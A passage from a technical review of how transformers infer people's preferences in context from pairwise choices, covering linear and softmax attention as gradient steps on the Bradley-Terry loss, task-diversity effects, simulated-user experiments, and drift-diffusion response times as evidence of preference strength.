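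So the linear-attention layer extracts the right summary of the labels but decodes it badly. If the distribution of pairs is fixed, a nonlinear decoder after the same layer could in principle undo the distortion. With one feature and pairs that differ by $\pm1$, the decoder is $\theta = \log\frac{1+\mu}{1-\mu}$, which recovers $\theta = 4$ from a moment of 0.964. With several features, the decoder needs the whole vector $\mu$, but the layer outputs only the number $\mu^\top U\tilde\phi_q$, so the network would also have to be slightly wider. A decoder fitted to one distribution of pairs would be wrong for another.

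Strong preferences still take many comparisons to measure. In the one-feature example, the standard error of the decoded $\theta$ is roughly $2\cosh(\theta/2)/\sqrt M$. Reducing it to 0.5 takes about 20 comparisons from a person with $\theta = 1$, 230 if $\theta = 4$ and 1,600 if $\theta = 6$. A person with $\theta = 4$ who makes only 16 choices has a 75% chance of picking the more detailed reply every time, in which case the decoder returns infinity. The practical complaint behind the impossibility claim is therefore reasonable. It is hard to tell from a few labels how strong a strong preference is, and a signal that carried this information directly would save many comparisons.

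### One layer performs one gradient step

Gradient descent gives another view of the linear layer's error. Starting from some estimate $\theta_k$, one step on the logistic loss gives

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{1}{2M}\,P\sum_{l=1}^M\Bigl(z_l - \tanh\!\left(\tfrac12\tilde\phi_l^\top\theta_k\right)\Bigr)\tilde\phi_l,$$

where $P$ is a matrix that plays the part of the step size (a preconditioner). The bracket is the difference between the label and the average label that the current estimate predicts for that pair. At $\theta_0 = 0$ the predicted average is zero for every pair, so the first step gives $\theta_1 = \tfrac12P\hat\mu$. The linear-attention layer's estimate is $U^\top\hat\mu$. The two are identical if $P = 2U^\top$, so the layer always performs one preconditioned gradient step from zero, whatever readout matrix it has learned.

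Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, prove the corresponding result for classification with any number of classes, showing that suitable weights make linear attention perform one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss. They also trained a linear attention layer on an artificial task with five classes, five features and 100 examples per prompt, and its predictions closely matched those of a gradient step. The labels in that task contain no noise, because each input belongs to the class with the nearest prototype vector.

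A single step stops too early. Return to the one-feature example and a person with $\theta = 4$ who supplies unlimited comparisons. With a step size of 4, which corresponds to $U = 2$, the estimates are:

| Gradient steps | Estimate of θ | Predicted probability of the more detailed reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 | 0.873 |
| 2 | 2.36 | 0.914 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 0.933 |
| 10 | 3.42 | 0.968 |
| 20 | 3.76 | 0.977 |
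| Limit | 4 | 0.982 |

The steps shrink because the hyperbolic tangent is nearly flat at this strength. Towards the end, each step closes only about 7% of the remaining gap.

If every layer of a network performed one step, adding layers would reduce the bias but not eliminate it. Each step in this example can raise the estimate by at most 2, so a network with $L$ layers can't return more than $2L$ and underestimates any stronger preference. Any fixed number of steps with a fixed step size limits the estimate in this way. But for people whose $\theta$ is below a known limit, enough layers make the error arbitrarily small.

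The first step starts at zero, where every comparison gets the same weight, so a plain average is enough. In later steps, the network also has to compute a sigmoid-shaped function of each comparison's current score. The constructions below differ mainly in how they compute this function.

Replacing linear attention with a single softmax layer doesn't remove the limit on the log-odds. Dragutinović and colleagues show that, for input vectors of length one, softmax attention can perform a step of kernel gradient descent, which gives more weight to examples that resemble the query. It also adjusts the step size to the number of such examples. Softmax attention outperformed linear attention on the harder versions of their task, and they attribute this to both features. But softmax weights sum to one, so the weighted average of $\pm1$ labels lies between $-1$ and $1$. The trained network multiplies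 this average by a constant, and the log-odds can't exceed that constant in magnitude. If a person's preferences are strong enough, their true log-odds will exceed it on some query.

*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that, for linear regression with Gaussian inputs and numerical labels, softmax and linear attention converge to the same predictions on long prompts, and both approach the Bayesian ideal. The equivalence doesn't hold exactly when the labels are choices, because the linear layer's log-odds keep growing as the options in the query move further apart, while the softmax average of binary labels levels off.

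### Deeper networks can carry out logistic regression

The general construction predates the impossibility claim by several years. In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer with several layers can fit generalised linear models in context. In these models, such as logistic regression, the average label is a fixed increasing function of a weighted sum of features.

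Each column of the input matrix has spare entries that hold the current estimate of the weights, and one attention layer updates that estimate by one gradient step. For logistic regression, the step requires the sigmoid of the current score, which the construction approximates with a sum of many ReLU functions, one per attention head. A ReLU is zero for negative inputs and equal to the input otherwise. For mathematical convenience, the paper also passes the attention weights through a ReLU instead of a softmax. Because the loss is convex, the small errors in each step add up across layers instead of compounding.

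Theorem 7 of Bai and colleagues states the cost. To reproduce the prediction of logistic regression to within $\varepsilon$, the network needs about

$$2\kappa\log\frac{L_g B_w B_x}{\varepsilon}$$

layers, and a number of heads per layer that grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Here $B_x$ bounds the length of the features, $L_g$ is the greatest slope of the sigmoid, which is $\tfrac14$, and $B_w$ is at least twice the length of the fitted $\theta$. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the greatest to the least curvature of the loss within a distance $B_w$ of zero.

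The paper calls these bounds mild, which is true for weak preferences. In the one-feature example, if the fitted $\theta$ is at most 1, then $\kappa = \cosh^2(1) \approx 2.4$ and 20 layers guarantee an accuracy of 0.01. If $\theta$ can be as large as 4, $\kappa$ rises to about 750 and the theorem requires about 7,900 layers. This is a weakness of the bound more than of the method, because when $\theta = 4$, 13 gradient steps with a step size of 4 already bring the predicted probability within 0.01 of the truth. Still, the guarantee is least useful for people with strong preferences, whom the linear layer also serves worst.

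Theorem 8 bounds a transformer's error relative to the person's true preference probabilities, not relative to logistic regression's predictions. Given $N$ examples with $d$ features, and labels that are noisy exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model, some transformer with on the order of $\log N$ layers predicts these probabilities with an average squared error of at most a constant times $d/N$. No method could improve on that rate in general. The same weights work for every $\theta$ up to a fixed length, but the number of heads may have to grow as fast as $d^3N$, up to logarithmic factors.

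This result refutes the claim about expressive architectures, at least for people within that limit. Theorem 8 involves no training population, so it applies whether or not the new person resembles anyone seen before. Sun and colleagues cite the work for its gradient-descent construction but don't discuss its result on logistic regression.

The guarantee also covers people who don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, for whom the network's expected loss approaches that of the best Bradley-Terry fit at the same rate $d/N$. In another construction, the transformer splits the examples in two, fits several candidate models to one part and uses the other to select among them. Bai and colleagues use this method to let a transformer choose the function that links score to label, which could help if some people's choices had Gaussian rather than logistic noise.

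Separated data have no finite estimate for a transformer to reproduce, so none of these guarantees applies to very short prompts such as the three choices made by the reader with $\theta = (1.5, -0.5)$.

All these theorems state that suitable weights exist. Bai and colleagues also prove that a transformer that minimises the loss on $n$ training prompts will do almost as well on new prompts as the best transformer of the same size, with a gap that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. They extend this to several problems, including logistic regression. But the result assumes that the minimiser has been found. The loss of a deep transformer isn't convex in its weights, so gradient training may not find it.

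### A Bradley-Terry step with two softmax heads

*A Theoretical Understanding of Self-Correction through In-context Alignment* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary softmax attention and the Bradley-Terry loss itself, but for a different problem. It studies how a language model can improve an answer after seeing criticism of its earlier attempts. The prompt contains one query $x$, several responses $y_i$, and a numerical reward $r_i$ for each response, and the goal is to produce a better response.

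Responses are vectors, and the model's current answer is $Wx$ for some matrix $W$. The reward assigned to a response is minus its squared distance from $Wx$. If $y_1$ has a higher reward than $y_2$ in the prompt, one gradient step on the Bradley-Terry loss changes the answer by

$$2\eta\,\bigl(y_1 - \beta_1y_1 - \beta_2y_2\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta_1, \beta_2$ are softmax weights that are larger for the response closer to the current answer. The answer moves towards the preferred response and away from a weighted average of both. One attention head can pick out $y_1$ by attending only to the response with the highest reward, and another can compute the weighted average, so two softmax heads suffice.

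For a ranking of $N$ responses, Wang and colleagues' construction needs $N-1$ blocks, each with three heads and a feed-forward network (a small network that processes each column separately). Each block handles the best remaining response and then masks it for the next block.

These proofs, too, show that suitable network weights exist. They leave out the hardest part of reward inference, which is estimating someone's tastes from inconsistent choices. The prompt states the rewards, and they determine the ranking with certainty. The rewards may be inaccurate, but the theorems show only that the network follows them. The network outputs an improved response without a probability. The result that carries over to preference inference is that softmax attention can supply the weights in a Bradley-Terry gradient, without hundreds of ReLU heads to approximate a sigmoid.

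### A trained layer, applied repeatedly

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, go further and prove that training can find the right layer. They replace the logistic loss with the exponential loss, $L(\theta) = \frac1M\sum_l e^{-z_l\tilde\phi_l^\top\theta}$ in the notation used here. Dividing its gradient by the loss gives

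$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_{l=1}^M w_l\,z_l\tilde\phi_l, \qquad w_l = \frac{e^{-z_l\tilde\phi_l^\top\theta}}{\sum_j e^{-z_j\tilde\phi_j^\top\theta}}.$$

The $w_l$ are softmax weights, so a softmax layer with one head can perform a step of this normalised gradient descent exactly. Bai and colleagues needed on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ heads for an approximation. Comparisons that contradict the current estimate get the most weight.

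For training, Zhang and Cao take a single layer whose weights all start at zero and teach it to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. With Gaussian features and enough examples per prompt (on the order of $d^2$), they prove that gradient training converges at a geometric rate. The resulting layer performs normalised steps even though its teacher performed ordinary ones. Applying this layer $L$ times in a row gives a looped transformer. The error in its estimate of the direction of $\theta$ is at most of order

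$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha L} + \frac{d\log\rho}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples in the prompt, $\alpha$ is the teacher's step size and $\rho$ is the largest of several quantities that include $n$ and $d$. The first term falls with depth and the second with data.

The bound holds for features from any log-concave distribution with mean zero, including Gaussian and Laplace distributions. Zhang and Cao call this out-of-distribution generalisation, but only the features are new. The training tasks already include every direction of $\theta$ equally often, so the theorem doesn't address generalisation to people with unfamiliar tastes. In their experiments with 20 and 30 features and 500 examples, the looped model followed the exact algorithm closely and beat ordinary gradient descent. They also trained looped models with 5, 10 and 20 layers from scratch. The 20-layer model learned weights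 with the predicted structure, though their proof doesn't cover this kind of training.

The main restriction is that every label equals the sign of $\tilde\phi^\top\theta$, without noise. Doubling $\theta$ then changes no label, so the strength of the preferences cannot be recovered, and the theorem guarantees only the direction of $\theta$. Such a model can pick the preferred option but has no basis for estimating the probability that it is preferred.

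Noisy labels would make the construction more informative. This is derived here and is not a result of the paper. The expression for a single step holds for any labels, and normalised gradient descent is ordinary gradient descent on $\log L$, which is convex. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the expected exponential loss on a pair is lowest when the score equals half the true log-odds. With unlimited comparisons, small enough steps and enough layers, the estimate therefore converges to $\theta^*/2$, and doubling it gives the right probabilities.

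It can also converge in a few layers. For the person with $\theta = 4$ in the one-feature example, a step size of 1 gives doubled estimates of 1.93, 3.48 and 3.99 after one, two and three layers. Ordinary gradient descent had reached only 2.64 by the third step. The layer that Zhang and Cao obtain by training has nearly the same form and should behave similarly if its step size isn't too large. But someone would have to add the factor of two by hand, because that training procedure doesn't reward correct probabilities. The exponential loss is also fragile on short prompts, where a single uncharacteristic choice can dominate the weights.

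### Training on noisy choices

Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues (2026), in *In-context classification*, analyse training with noisy logistic labels and ask whether the predicted probabilities are right. Their model is again a linear-attention layer with a logistic output. Each task has $\theta = \beta w$, where the direction $w$ is drawn uniformly from the unit sphere and the strength $\beta$ is the same for all tasks. The features are standard Gaussian.

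When the number of features is large, they find that the predicted log-odds for a new query behave like

$$R = a_1C_\beta\,G + \sqrt{\frac{a_2}{2\alpha_{\text{test}}} + (a_2-a_1^2)\,C_\beta^2}\;G',$$

while the true log-odds are $\beta G$. Here $G$ and $G'$ are independent standard Gaussian variables, $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ is the number of examples per feature at test time, and $C_\beta$ is a constant determined by $\beta$. The numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ describe the trained readout matrix.

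The formula separates three sources of error. The scale of the predictions is wrong unless $a_1C_\beta = \beta$. The term with $\alpha_{\text{test}}$ is sampling noise from a short prompt. The term with $a_2 - a_1^2$ measures how far the readout matrix is from a multiple of the identity, and comes from training on too few tasks. Only the sampling noise shrinks as the test prompt grows. A layer trained on short prompts learns to give less weight to its noisy moments, so it remains underconfident however many comparisons a new person supplies.

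Training requires many tasks because the readout matrix has about $d^2$ entries to learn. Without regularisation, a finite optimum exists only if there are more than about $2d^2$ tasks, and this threshold rises with the strength of the preferences and the length of the prompts. For 64 features, this means more than 8,000 people. The paper's simulations, which use 64 features and 256 examples per prompt, agree closely with the predicted errors.

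With long prompts and many training tasks, the layer recovers the correct log-odds. This is compatible with Theorem 2 because everyone has the same strength $\beta$, which lets a single multiplier correct the moment for every task. A layer trained on people with $\beta = 1$ would estimate a strength of about 1.8 for someone with $\beta = 4$.

The theory covers only linear attention. For standard softmax attention, Rysmakhanov and colleagues observe qualitatively similar behaviour in experiments but do not prove a theorem. None of the proofs discussed here shows that gradient training makes a softmax transformer predict correct probabilities when choices are noisy and people differ in how strong their preferences are.

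Even perfect training might not produce the logistic regression that Bai and colleagues construct. The training loss rewards Bayesian prediction, which relies on a prior learned from the training population. A perfectly trained network could therefore stay wrong about people whom that population doesn't cover, even though weights exist that would work for them. Reliance on the prior could also explain why GPT-2 does worse on unfamiliar people, which Sun and colleagues observe and take as evidence of a limit in the labels.

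## Simulations with artificial users

With artificial users, an experimenter knows each user's θ and can make new users as different from the training population as desired. Sun and colleagues tested two models this way, and both did clearly worse on users unlike those in training. The experiment doesn't show whether the drop came from missing information in the labels or from a learned prior.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar people

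Sun and colleagues drew the features of each option from fixed distributions and the θ of each training person from a mixture of two Gaussians. Test people came either from that mixture or from a third Gaussian that the training never used. One model was the linear-attention layer. The other was GPT-2, the architecture of an early language model, with 124 million parameters and ordinary softmax attention. Given only choices as demonstrations, the models reached these accuracies:

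| Model | People from the training mixture | People from the third Gaussian | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 0.936 | 0.783 | 0.153 |
| GPT-2 | 0.925 | 0.694 | 0.231 |

GPT-2 loses more, although the theorem about asymptotic bias covers only the linear layer. Sun and colleagues argue that limited capacity can't be the cause because both models fail, and they conclude that the cause is the limit on what binary labels can convey.

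The numbers don't fit that conclusion well. On the unfamiliar people, linear attention got 78% of the queries right from labels alone. If both models received the same kind of prompt, the labels contained enough information for 78%, so missing information can't explain GPT-2's 69%. Both groups' choices follow the same Bradley-Terry model, and enough of them will identify θ whether or not training included anyone similar. So either the models learned something in training that helped with one group and hurt with the other, or one group's choices were harder to predict by any method.

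The second possibility is hard to rule out, because the paper doesn't state whether a correct prediction is one that matches the noisy label or the option with the higher reward. If it is the noisy label and the difference features are Gaussian, someone who knew θ exactly would be right with probability $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(s|g|)]$, where $g$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $s$ is the typical size of the difference in reward. This upper limit on accuracy is 0.936 for $s \approx 8.5$ and 0.783 for $s \approx 2.1$. If the third Gaussian produced people with weaker preferences, linear attention's accuracy could have dropped to 0.783 even if its predictions were the best possible.

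I would not push this too far, as GPT-2 falls well below linear attention on the same people.

That gap has to come from GPT-2. Versions of both models that also receive response times score close to 0.9 on the new people. However, they use choices averaged over several annotators, which may raise the highest achievable score.

A comparison with logistic regression would help settle this. If logistic regression did well on the third Gaussian, the labels contained the necessary information and the transformers failed to use it. Sun and colleagues do not report this comparison for this experiment, nor do they report the number of features, the prompt lengths, the means and variances of the Gaussians, or any error bars.

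Nor does the table test the theorem, which concerns probabilities rather than accuracy.

### How a learned prior could cause the drop

Suppose the features are standard Gaussian, half of the training population cares only about detail, and the other half cares only about formality, just as strongly. Training on this population rewards the ideal Bayesian predictor, which infers a person's type and then applies that type's weights.

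If a user likes detail and formality equally, the predictor comes to assign high probability to one type or the other, and either way its estimate points 45 degrees away from her θ. With standard Gaussian features, two weight vectors order a pair differently with probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The predictor therefore orders a quarter of all pairs wrongly, and more comparisons don't help. If each type is a narrow Gaussian instead of a single point, enough comparisons will correct the estimate, but narrower Gaussians require more of them.

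A linear-attention layer can't sort people into types, but its readout matrix also reflects the population. Consider a layer trained with 16 demonstrations per prompt. In the direction of detail, the preference moments of the training people have a typical size of 0.6, and in the direction of formality only 0.1. Sampling noise in the moment has a variance of about 0.04 for detail and 0.06 for formality. The best multiplier for a noisy measurement, in squared error, is the variance of the signal divided by the variance of signal plus noise:

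$$\frac{0.36}{0.36+0.04} = 0.90, \qquad \frac{0.01}{0.01+0.062} \approx 0.14.$$

The layer learns to treat apparent opinions about formality as noise. For the person who likes both equally, its estimate is about 36 degrees off, and it orders only 80% of pairs correctly even with unlimited comparisons at test time. Training with cross-entropy changes the exact multipliers but should have a similar effect.

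This could explain why GPT-2 lost more. A linear layer applies the same matrix to everyone, so its estimate changes in proportion to the person's moment. A deep network can learn to recognise the training groups and assign each person to the nearest one. Sun and colleagues didn't examine what either model had learned, so this is a conjecture, but networks have behaved similarly in experiments on simpler tasks.

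### Memorising the training tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression with a fixed pool of tasks. Each task was a vector of 8 weights drawn from a standard Gaussian, and each prompt contained up to 16 examples with noisy numerical labels. They varied the size of the pool and compared the network's predictions with those of two ideal estimators. The first averages the vectors in the pool, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. The second is ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the estimate towards zero. It is optimal when tasks are drawn from the whole Gaussian rather than the pool.

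With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the pool estimator, which is given the pool of training tasks. The network did very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the pool grew, its behavior gradually approached ridge regression. Training on more prompts per task brought the network closer to the pool estimator until the pool reached a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above that threshold, more prompts per task brought it closer to ridge regression, even though ridge regression has a higher training loss.

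Raventós and colleagues also tested networks on tasks halfway between two training vectors. A network trained on 32 tasks did no better than the pool estimator. One trained on 1,024 tasks did better than the pool estimator but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

The threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer with 4 layers, and adding layers raised it. Larger networks apparently need more tasks before they stop memorising, at least up to some size, which would be consistent with GPT-2's larger loss. The threshold also roughly doubled with each doubling of the number of features, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 features to about 65,000 with 32. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

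Later work broadly supports this. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss always falls, but the test loss rises when there are few training tasks and falls when there are many. A developer who tests a reward model only on users from the training data could therefore keep training it while it gets worse for everyone else. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the transition from memorising to generalising still occurs when the training tasks favour some directions over others, and that it doesn't depend on which tasks are used for testing.

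*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) comes closer to preferences, because its labels depend on a weighted sum of features through a nonlinear function. With 24 features and 1.2 million training prompts, increasing the pool from 24 to 192 training tasks narrowed the performance gap between training tasks and unseen ones. For the kernel learner, one of two types studied, the gap narrowed partly because accuracy on the training tasks fell. A reward model might likewise have to give up some accuracy on familiar users to serve new ones.

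Memorisation can also be partial. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) measures it for each training task by checking whether a network beats the general procedure on sequences from that task. The paper hypothesises that above a critical level of diversity, a network settles on the general procedure and never enters the memorising phase.

### New people from the same population, or from a different one

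A large pool of training tasks doesn't solve the problem that Sun and colleagues raise. Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same Gaussian as the training pool. Above the threshold, the network had in effect learned that Gaussian from a finite sample and used it as a prior. When the tasks came from a Laplace distribution instead, the network learned the estimator that is optimal for that distribution, so even the "general" procedure was fitted to a particular population of tasks.

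Sun and colleagues don't report how many different people they used in training. If there were few, GPT-2 may have memorised them. If every prompt had a new θ, GPT-2 couldn't have memorised individual people, but it could still have learned the two-Gaussian mixture as its prior. Drawing more people from the same mixture wouldn't help with the third Gaussian, because the training population would have to be broader.

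Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, separate these two meanings of diversity and analyse breadth. They study linear regression with one layer of linear attention. They draw the task vectors from several Gaussians, each concentrated on its own subspace (a limited set of directions and their combinations). They prove that the trained layer works for tasks that combine directions from different subspaces, even combinations with zero probability in training. It fails for tasks outside the span of the training directions, with an error that depends on the angle between the task and that span. Their experiments extend the findings to GPT-2 and nonlinear functions.

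Suppose some training users care only about detail and others only about formality. By analogy, the layer should be able to handle a user who cares about both, but not one who cares about humour, which never influenced anyone's choices in training. The result carries over only partly to preferences, because Kwon and colleagues use numerical labels. With choices as labels, the layer would still misjudge strong preferences, and a deep network might still treat a new user as one of the types it saw in training.

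Kwon and colleagues also describe why findings on unfamiliar tasks conflict. Some studies of linear regression found in-context learning robust to unfamiliar tasks, while a later study found that it generally succeeds only on familiar language data. In other experiments, networks trained on task vectors from a patch of the unit sphere generalised beyond the patch once it was large enough. If the third Gaussian of Sun and colleagues lay in directions that the training mixture barely covered, these results would lead us to expect a large drop. Training on a wider mixture, still with labels only, would test this directly. If the drop disappeared, the labels could not have been the bottleneck.

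### Choosing actions for three groups of users

In other simulations, the model has to act on what it infers. Lau, Choi and colleagues introduced the Preference Pretrained Transformer in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning* (2024). It selects a response to a question based on a history of the user's earlier choices. They trained it with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones without fitting a separate reward model.

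The test was a contextual bandit, in which the learner repeatedly sees a situation and picks one of several actions. Each question was a point in a three-dimensional cube and had four possible responses. Three groups of users annotated the training data, which contained 500 or 1,000 questions. The first group annotated all of the questions, the second 80% and the third 60%. Each history lasted 15 turns, and the transformer had 6 layers.

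The baseline, Personalized Soups, trained a separate transformer for each of the three groups and formed 100 weighted mixtures of them. After each choice, it switched to the mixture that best explained the user's choices so far. Lau and colleagues report the results only as curves. The single transformer earned more reward than the baseline for all three groups and for a user with mixed tastes. Its reward rose over the 15 turns, while the baseline's fluctuated.

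This inference problem is fairly easy because each group ranks the four responses in its own fixed order. For a familiar user, the transformer only has to distinguish three of the 24 possible rankings. The 50 test questions came from the training set. The mixed user's reward was a randomly weighted average of the three groups' rewards, so it lay within the range that training covered. Lau and colleagues didn't test a user whose tastes lay outside that range, though they describe the model as able to adapt to any user preference.

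### Acting from comparisons of steps and trajectories

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, where actions have consequences over many steps. The transformers are never given a reward. In the step-wise setting, each comparison shows which of two actions is better in a given situation. In the trajectory-level setting, it shows only which of two complete runs is better. The researchers generated all the preferences with a Bradley-Terry model.

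The simplest of their three tests is also the closest to reward inference as defined here. It is a dueling bandit, in which the learner chooses pairs from a fixed set of options, sees which option in each pair wins, and tries to identify the best one overall. Each task had 20 options with 10 features each, a reward linear in the features, and 200 comparisons. Dong and colleagues trained a transformer on 100,000 of these tasks. On new tasks, it found good options much faster than Double Thompson Sampling, a leading algorithm for this problem. It also did well when the comparisons were selected by a different rule than in training.

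The transformer had a considerable advantage, though. Double Thompson Sampling estimates each pair's win rate separately, and 20 options form 190 pairs, so with 200 comparisons it gets about one per pair. The transformer could use the shared features and the prior distribution of θ. The prior matters a lot here because the choices are so noisy. A typical difference in reward is about 0.45, so the better option wins only about 61% of the time. By a rough calculation, all 200 comparisons together carry about as much information about θ as the prior does. A Bayesian logistic regression with the same features would have been a more informative baseline.

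The other two tests involve movement:

| | DarkRoom | Meta-World reach |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find an unknown goal on a 10 × 10 grid | Move a robot hand to a point in space |
| Training tasks | 80 goals | 45 targets |
| Held-out tasks | 20 goals | 5 targets |
| Length of a run | 100 steps | 150 steps |

At test time, the models received at most three recorded runs with preferences and could not explore further. Dong and colleagues compared them with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which receives rewards and learns from examples of optimal actions, and with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that they trained from scratch on each test task for 1,000 episodes. They report returns only in graphs.

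With step-wise preferences in DarkRoom, DPT was consistently best, but the preference-based models matched it when the recorded runs were high quality. In Meta-World, the model trained only on preferences beat DPT. Trajectory-level preferences gave weaker results, though the models still outperformed Soft Actor-Critic in Meta-World.

The held-out goals were new, but as Dong and colleagues note, they came from the same distribution as the training goals. The results are therefore evidence about in-distribution tasks. In DarkRoom, the training goals occupied 80 of the 100 squares, so a new goal was nearly always next to familiar ones.

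### Why good actions don't reveal a reward function

A model can act well in these tasks without estimating a reward. The step-wise labels in Dong and colleagues' experiments depend on how good each action is if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. In DarkRoom, the labels therefore favour actions that lead towards the goal, and a model that learns to follow them doesn't need to work out what is rewarded. Most of the recorded runs also come from partly competent agents heading for the goal, so the places they visit indicate its approximate location even without labels. The paper has no control with scrambled labels to show how much the preferences contribute. Its appendix also lists the target position as part of what the agent observes in Meta-World. If the transformers received that observation, they could have reached the target without inferring anything from preferences.

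For trajectory-level preferences, Dong and colleagues train a network to assign a reward to every step, requiring only that the total rewards rank the trajectories correctly. They don't claim to recover the original reward. Many reward functions can produce the same ranking of two trajectories, for example one that gives all the reward at the goal and one that spreads it along the way.

Dong and colleagues' step-wise method has no separate reward model. In ordinary direct preference optimisation, one can estimate the difference in reward between two actions from the probabilities the model gives them. Dong and colleagues give the rejected action less weight in the objective, which improved performance in DarkRoom. With unequal weights, however, that estimate is no longer valid, so the model's probabilities are harder to interpret as preferences.

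Perfect choices are little evidence that a model has inferred the rest of the reward function. In the task of Lau and colleagues, a user who values the four responses at 7, 5, 3 and 1 and another who values them at 7, 1, 3 and 5 have the same favourite, so a model that always picks it earns full reward from both. Removing the favourite from the options would test whether the model has inferred more, because the first user would then want the second response and the other user the fourth. Even a correct choice there would establish only the ranking. Testing whether the model has also inferred the sizes of the differences would require comparing its predicted probabilities with how often each user chooses one response over another.

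## Human choices and response times as a signal of preference strength

People tend to decide quickly when they much prefer one option and slowly when they like both about equally. Sun and colleagues therefore give the transformer each choice's response time as well as its label, and claim that, for any user, this removes the linear-attention layer's bias. Their proof assumes a particular model of how people decide, and that several people with identical tastes judge every pair.

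### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model is the standard account in psychology of how people choose between two options. A person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries. The evidence starts at zero, and after time $\tau$ it is

$$S(\tau) = v\tau + W(\tau), \qquad v = \tilde\phi^\top\theta,$$

where $W$ is Brownian motion, a random fluctuation whose variance grows in proportion to time. The drift $v$ is the difference in reward. The person picks B if the evidence reaches $+\tfrac12$ and A if it reaches $-\tfrac12$, and the response time $t$ is the moment when this happens.

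The average fluctuation at that moment is zero, so the average evidence is $v\,\mathbb{E}[t]$. But the evidence at that moment is also exactly $z/2$. Therefore

$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[z] = v\,\mathbb{E}[t], \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} = 2v.$$

The choice probabilities follow from the quantity $e^{-2vS(\tau)}$, whose expected value stays at 1. If $p$ is the probability of choosing B, then $p\,e^{-v} + (1-p)\,e^{v} = 1$, which gives $p = \sigma(v)$. This is the Bradley-Terry model. It follows that

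$$\mathbb{E}[z] = \tanh(v/2), \qquad \mathbb{E}[t] = \frac{\tanh(v/2)}{2v},$$

with an average time of $\tfrac14$ when $v = 0$.

| v | Average label | Average time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 0.231 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.083 | 12 |

Between $v = 4$ and $v = 6$, the average label nearly levels off, rising by only 3%, while the average response time still falls by 31%.

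### A readout matrix that suits everyone

Sun and colleagues assume that $K$ annotators with the same $\theta$ judge every pair. They average the labels and the times for each pair, giving $\bar z_l$ and $\bar t_l$, and use the ratio in place of the label. The layer's output for a query is then

$$\hat o_q = \hat s^\top U\tilde\phi_q, \qquad \hat s = \frac1M\sum_{l=1}^M \frac{\bar z_l}{\bar t_l}\,\tilde\phi_l.$$

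When $K$ is large, each ratio is close to $2\tilde\phi_l^\top\theta$, so with many demonstrations $\hat s$ approaches $2\Sigma\theta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the difference features. This limit no longer contains the hyperbolic tangent, so setting $U = \Sigma^{-1}$ gives an output of $2\theta^\top\tilde\phi_q$, twice the true log-odds, for every $\theta$.

The layer is trained to predict the query's own ratio with a squared-error loss. Sun and colleagues state in Theorem 3 that this loss is strongly convex and that $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the only matrix that minimizes it when $N$ and $K$ are unlimited. With finite $N$ and $K$, the learned matrix is within order $1/\sqrt N + 1/\sqrt K$ of $\Sigma^{-1}$. The features and the training population's $\theta$ must span all dimensions, but otherwise the population's preferences don't affect the limit. When the layer is trained on labels alone,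 which preferences it gets right depends on the population.

Corollary 1 then bounds the error for a new person with any $\theta_{\text{new}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl(\hat o_q - 2\theta_{\text{new}}^\top\tilde\phi_q\bigr)^2 \le C\left(\frac1M + \frac1N + \frac1K + \frac1{\sqrt{NK}}\right).$$

The new person's tastes can be unfamiliar, but the pairs they judge must still follow the training distribution.

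### Simulated users, and a missing control

Sun and colleagues simulated response times for their artificial users with this same drift-diffusion model. The accuracies with response times were as follows, with the change from the label-only version in brackets:

| Model | People from the training mixture | People from the third Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 0.878 (−0.058) | 0.891 (+0.108) |
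| GPT-2 | 0.905 (−0.020) | 0.875 (+0.181) |

The response-time versions did much better on new people and somewhat worse on familiar ones. This would make sense if those versions relied less on the training population, as Theorem 3 suggests for the linear layer. The linear layer scored higher on new people than on familiar ones, so the new people's choices can't have been much harder to predict, unless Sun and colleagues scored the two versions against different labels.

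But the response times may not explain the improvement. Averaged labels are enough to estimate the strength of a preference, since $v = 2\,\mathrm{artanh}(\mathbb{E}[z])$. Sun and colleagues describe the baseline as using only binary labels, but don't report whether it received the averaged choices or how large $K$ was. If it received one choice per pair, the version with response times also had $K$ times as many choices. A fair control would give both versions the same averaged choices and shuffle the response times in one.

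Response times should help when preferences are strong, even if choices are averaged over several annotators. If ten annotators judge a pair with $v = 4$, there is an 83% chance that they all agree. The formula above then gives infinity, but their average response time still helps show whether $v$ is nearer 4 or 6.

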